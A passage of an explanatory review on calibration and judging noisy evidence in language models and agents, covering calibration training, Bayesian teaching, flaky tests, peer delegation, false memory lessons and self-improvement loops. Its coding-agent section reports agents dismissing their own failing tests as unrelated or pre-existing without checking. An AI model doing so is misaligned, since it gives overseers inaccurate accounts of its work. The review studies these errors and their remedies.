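| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error on HotpotQA (points) | Calibration error on six other datasets (points) |
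|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0 | 37 | 46 |
| Reward for correct answers, plus classifier | 63.0 | 7 | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 21 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model stated almost 100 percent confidence every time. The improvement in calibration over the base model on HotpotQA therefore came from higher accuracy, and calibration got worse on other datasets. RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, but a large error remained on the other datasets.

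RLCR's confidence was also less informative than its low calibration error suggests. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62 percent confidence would have scored 0.24. Most of RLCR's gain came from matching its average confidence to its accuracy, and a smaller part came from giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The training reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 9 points even when it skipped that analysis.

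Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with RLCR. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3 percent. This is consistent with the derivation above, which describes the best possible model but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Ma and colleagues argue that, in an overconfident model, the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method therefore applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the stated confidence. It also compares the confidence partly with the share of correct answers in a group of replies, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong result. Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 43.5 to 12.8 points.

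The starting model also matters, because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model sometimes states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models on examples with a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without reducing accuracy.

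### Consistent probabilities and Bayesian updating

A forecaster's probabilities should also fit together. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for each such probability separately, using 24 pairs of events about weather and politics. The sums that should have been zero were usually positive, as they are for people. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully consistent.

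One explanation is that the models, like people, pull every estimate toward 50 percent. Suppose the true values are 30, 20 and 50 percent. If each estimate moves a fifth of the way toward 50 percent, they become 34, 26 and 50, and the sum is 10 points instead of zero.

Good calibration doesn't rule out this kind of error. If half of the events in a test occur, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, but the sum above is then 50 points. So the better calibration of newer commercial models doesn't show that their probabilities are consistent. Some evidence on consistency comes from smaller models after training. When the RLCR model gave several competing answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to about 100 percent. On unfamiliar datasets the total was often above 100, though closer to it than for the model trained with the ordinary reward.

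Another kind of training teaches models to update their beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. The models didn't know the user's preferences, but after each round they learned which flight the user had wanted. The researchers compared the models with a program that starts with a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

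They then trained two versions of Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, one to imitate the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and the other to imitate an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight. The table shows accuracy on new sets of flights.

| Player | After one round (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 52 | 77 |
| People | 43 | 57 |
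| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2, untrained | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2, trained on the oracle | 49 | 58 |
| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian program | 51 | 71 |

Training a model to imitate a Bayesian program's educated guesses worked better than training it to imitate an oracle's correct answers, possibly because the oracle's choices depend on preferences that the model can't yet know. If the evidence gives one flight a 70 percent chance of being the right one, the oracle recommends it in only 70 percent of such cases, and training on those choices teaches the model to do the same. The Bayesian program recommends that flight every time, so its examples are less noisy and teach the model to maximize.

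The model trained on the Bayesian program also improved at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products, so it had learned more than a rule about flights. But the training examples contained recommendations without stated probabilities, and the tests measured accuracy. The results show that a model can learn to act on accumulating evidence, but not whether it can also report how strong that evidence is.

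## Agents that work in noisy environments

An *agent* here is a language model that works through many steps and uses tools, such as running the code it writes. Agents constantly have to judge weak evidence. A test may fail because the new code is wrong or because a server was slow, and a helper that has just given a wrong answer may still be right most of the time. Developers who test agents face the same difficulty. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a failed run can come from a real defect, the randomness of sampling, something in the environment or a mixture of these.

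### A test that fails by chance

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it both passes and fails on the same version of the code. Suppose a test fails by chance on 20 percent of runs. It fails, an agent edits the code, and the next run passes. The test would have passed 80 percent of the time even if the edit did nothing, so the pass multiplies the odds that the edit worked by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. An agent that thought the edit had a 50 percent chance of working should now raise its estimate to about 56 percent.

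After a useless edit, the chance of n passes in a row is

0.8ⁿ

If the edit did nothing, the probability that every run passes is 5.5 percent for 13 runs and 4.4 percent for 14, so the agent needs 14 straight passes to bring it below 5 percent. Even then, the agent can't be 95 percent sure that the edit worked. If one in ten such edits works, 14 passes raise the probability that this one did to about 72 percent.

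By the same standard, rarer failures take more passes to rule out: 59 for a test that fails 5 percent of the time and 299 for one that fails 1 percent. The software consultancy thoughtbot describes this problem in *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*. Claude ran a group of flaky tests in batches while repairing them. Batches of five were enough while errors appeared in 20 percent of runs, but the remaining errors required batches of ten, fifty and finally a hundred. A batch of five misses a 20 percent failure about a third of the time, and a hundred clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 percent.

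An agent that keeps its edit after a pass and tries another after a failure follows a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. It would accept a useless first edit 80 percent of the time, and one of its first two useless edits 96 percent of the time.

Rerunning the unchanged code before editing anything takes less work. A flaky test that fails 20 percent of the time has an 80 percent chance of passing on the first rerun, which would show that it can pass without an edit. If the test fails three more times in a row, a 20 percent failure rate is a poor explanation, because three such failures would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Once the agent knows that the old code fails every time, a single pass after the edit is strong evidence that the edit worked.

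### What coding agents do after a failure

None of the studies below gave agents a test with a known rate of random failure, so the idea that coding agents mistake a lucky pass for a successful fix is an inference from simpler tasks. In the closest measurements, agents made the opposite mistake of dismissing failures without checking them.

In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in stages, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. The agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of them, but it had checked by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those. Some of these explanations may have been right. However, *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which only 2 to 16 percent of test failures in large software projects were flaky, so an agent shouldn't assume that a failure is noise.

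Rerunning a test helps only if the agent learns something from it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran one group of tests 22 times without changing the code again, until it ran out of steps. Another agent ran a test eight times while searching the output for the cause of a failure. It then temporarily removed its own edits, ran the test again and correctly traced the failure to the environment.

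Agents often can't identify a flaky test by reading it. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), the test code and run log were enough to find a cause for only 42 percent of 86 flaky tests. Agents may also write some of the flaky tests. An automatic check in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) flagged agent-written tests as flaky about 45 percent more often than human-written ones, though a flagged test isn't necessarily flaky.

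In *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), reviewers attributed 47 of 257 unresolved software tasks to agents mishandling tool failures, such as timeouts and invalid output. The tool failures weren't necessarily random, so the figure doesn't measure how well agents judge chance.

### Choosing between unreliable helpers

In the July 2026 delegation study described earlier, Choi and colleagues found that models often gave nearly all of 50 questions to one of two peers, sometimes the worse one. They did this even though every prompt showed how often they had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

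A careful player can choose the worse peer by chance when one peer is right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. If each peer answers 25 questions, the better one gets fewer right about one time in five. Relying on the worse peer for all 50 questions also loses only five correct answers on average.

Other conditions provide stronger evidence of a problem. Qwen2.5-7B often sent nearly all its questions to a peer that was right 10 percent of the time, even though the other was right half the time. If each peer were asked ten questions, the worse one would match or beat the better one only about 3 percent of the time. Questions also went mostly to one peer in runs where both were equally good.

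Choi and colleagues then had groups of models discuss harder questions. On a science test, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been a reasonable choice, since the other available models were similarly small, but GPT-5 hardly tried the others.

In another experiment, ten copies of Qwen held different documents, and the experimenters changed which copies held the relevant ones from question to question. The agents therefore couldn't tell from past success which peer to ask next, but they often settled on one anyway, and they did worse than agents that chose peers at random. Always asking the same peer shouldn't lower the chance of finding the right document when every peer is equally likely to have it, so their worse results probably have another cause, such as several agents copying one peer's mistake.

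### False lessons in memory

Many agents write lessons after a task and read them before later ones. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes agents that are told only whether an attempt passed or failed. They store a false cause for the result and act on it in later attempts. An agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails may never try it again, which would be a suffix failure caused by its own notes. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) adds that an agent's actions produce the experiences it stores next, so acting on a false lesson can shape the evidence for it.

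In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran a test close to the one proposed earlier, in which a new copy of a model receives a false rule and then makes a choice. The test used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent.

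In the main condition, an earlier run had used the better tool and failed by chance. Each of 11 models wrote a lesson from that run. In a new conversation, the same model then saw the log, the earlier result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. One more failure wasn't enough to make the better tool's record worse than the other tool's.

When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, the models chose the worse tool only 0.4 percent of the time, so seeing the failure hardly affected them by itself. With the lesson, they chose it 11.6 percent of the time, which would lower the success rate of the next run by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these conditions. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

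Some of the switching may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log included no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure could have meant that the tool was broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks and 4 points in the others. The 4-point effect is a clear error. Even in the tasks with the larger effect, the lesson added no evidence beyond the log and the reported result.

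Nakayashiki also tried two other instructions for writing lessons. One told the model to judge the decision by the information the agent had beforehand. The other used the same wording after successes as after failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, including the six models with the clearest effects.

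| Model | Ordinary lesson (%) | Told to judge the decision (%) | "No change" allowed (%) | Irrelevant note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
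| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

The models read one lesson once and didn't run the tools. The experiment therefore measures a single error, and we can only infer how such errors would build up over a long deployment.

### Lucky scores in automated research

Some agents improve their own instructions or programs by proposing changes and keeping those that score higher. Suppose an agent tests four new versions of its instructions, all exactly as good as the current one. If the measured differences have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest-scoring version will appear about 8 points better than the current one on average. Errors this large are realistic with 16 test questions. With 256 questions, both the standard deviation and the false gain shrink to about 2 points.

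Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored the results on 600 questions not used to select the instructions. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When a newer Qwen model started from good instructions and used 16 questions, it appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

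Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found similar problems on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A single trial identified the better of two proposed changes 49.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. Over whole runs, recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but repeated tests of the same versions showed changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

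Zeng and colleagues argue that good changes exist but that the agents can't identify them. In one of their examples, the best of 100 changes scored 8.3 points above the average over 160 trials. This is weak evidence, because luck alone could put the best of 100 equally good changes up to about 10 points ahead. A better comparison, which picked the best change for each task and allowed for luck, still showed an advantage of about 3.3 points.

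In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), research agents developed a program that plays the video game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points in the random games used to select it but lost 0.7 points in new games.

These results directly measure noise being counted as improvement. But in Hu and Tang's loops, for example, a fixed rule kept the higher score, so the results show a fault in the procedure and don't necessarily show that the model held a false belief.

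### Comparing the remedies

The table lists the most relevant measurement for each remedy.

| Remedy | Measured result | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit algorithm in code | Runs ending with the worse peer fell from 50 to 0 percent | Needs a list of options and a measurable reward |
| Summary of counts | Mixed results; runs with peers still polarized | Hides the order of outcomes |
| DORA Explorer | Suffix failures fell from 85 to 0 percent in a bandit task | Extra tokens; needs token probabilities |
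| Repeated trials before adoption | No gain over whole self-improvement runs | Rejects some real improvements |
| Fresh data | Removed the average bias in reported gains | Extra tests; single estimates remain noisy |
| "No change" as an answer | Wrong tool choices fell from 11.6 to 3.1 percent | May miss a real change |

#### Algorithms and counts

A further test by Choi and colleagues supports running the algorithm in code. One peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Qwen2.5-7B ended with the worse peer in half of the runs, as often as if it had picked at random. This fell to 23 percent when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores and the model only had to choose. The rate was also zero when the program made the choice itself. If there were 30 runs, as the percentages suggest, the true rate behind a result of zero could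 still be nearly 10 percent.

The calculation takes almost no computation, though the algorithm still has to use some rounds on the worse peer. It also works only when someone has defined the options and the reward, which is easy for two helpers but hard for an open-ended repair. Summarizing counts takes equally little computation and helped Qwen in Austin and colleagues' farming game, but the peer experiment shows that a model can be given accurate counts and still choose badly.

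#### DORA Explorer

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tried to make models explore without training them. When the model decides to explore, it lists 20 possible actions, and the program removes any that it has already tried in the same situation. The program then gives each remaining action a score

s = 0.8 × average log probability − 0.2 × variance

where both terms describe the tokens of the action, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λs), so a higher λ favors the model's preferred actions more strongly. For the bandit task, λ rose over the game on a fixed schedule.

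The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B in the five-button game of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, played here for 500 rounds.

| Player | Best button (% of choices) | Suffix failures (% of runs) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 1 | 13 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 68 | 0 | 35 |
| Llama with DORA Explorer | 70 | 0 | 29 |
| Thompson sampling | 74 | 0 | 26 |
| UCB | 82 | 1 | 18 |

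Raising the temperature produced most of the improvement, and the standard algorithms did better still. DORA Explorer's remaining advantage is uncertain because each version of Llama had only 20 runs. The method is more useful when actions are sentences that nobody can list in advance. In the text game TextWorld, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45 percent with DORA Explorer and 31 percent with ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and action. Llama also got stuck in loops much less often. However, escaping loops is a different skill from judging random rewards. Llama also did better with ReAct in two of the four other text games.

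DORA Explorer used about twice as many tokens as a prompt that asked for exploration. It needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with many commercial models.

#### Repeated trials

Repeating a trial reduces false acceptances, but the number of repetitions can be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

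2 × (2.8/Δ)² × variance of a single run

runs. Zeng and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of about 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench, and papers in the field report a median advantage of 3.4 points. That requires 23 runs of each method, whereas most papers use one.

Simple confirmation rules reject fewer useless changes than they seem to. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents accept a change at once if its score beats the current best by more than two standard deviations of a single run, and they retest smaller gains once. If the current best's score comes from one typical run and the noise is normally distributed, this rule still accepts about 35 percent of useless changes, compared with 50 percent if the agents accepted every higher score.

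Stricter rules for accepting changes keep out more useless changes but also reject more real improvements. *ScienceClaw* (2026) analyzes a change tested on two cases, where a useless change looks better on each case with probability p and worse with the same probability. Accepting any net gain lets a useless change through with probability 2p − 3p², while requiring both cases to improve lets it through with probability p². If p is 0.2, the stricter rule reduces false acceptances from 28 to 4 percent. But if a good change helps on each case 60 percent of the time and hurts 10 percent of the time, the stricter rule also reduces its chance of being accepted from 72 to 36 percent.

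This tradeoff may explain why Hu and Tang found no benefit from stricter rules over whole runs. Choosing a change on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half led to a final score 1.6 points lower than keeping whatever scored best, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a standard significance test lowered the score by 7 to 12 points on one task.

#### Fresh data and the option to change nothing

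There is better evidence that fresh questions help measure progress than that they help create it. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which increased the number of evaluations by about a tenth. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which can still hide a small gain.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, applied the idea to memory. Their system temporarily tries out a lesson on cases where it should help, on similar cases where it might not apply, and on tasks the agent could already do. It stores the lesson only if it helps on the first group and does little harm on the others. It may narrow a lesson once before rejecting it. Of the stored lessons, 3.6 percent were harmful, a lower share than with the methods they compared it to. Testing each lesson requires many extra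 runs and a reliable way to check the results. If the tests are flaky, the system also has to repeat them.

Letting a model answer "no change" adds only a sentence to the prompt, and the same idea helped most models with random number series. But Nakayashiki's version also changed the rest of the instruction, so the option may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment also included no tool whose reliability had changed, so an agent that dismissed every failure as chance would have scored perfectly. *FeatureArc* shows that coding agents readily dismiss failures they haven't checked.
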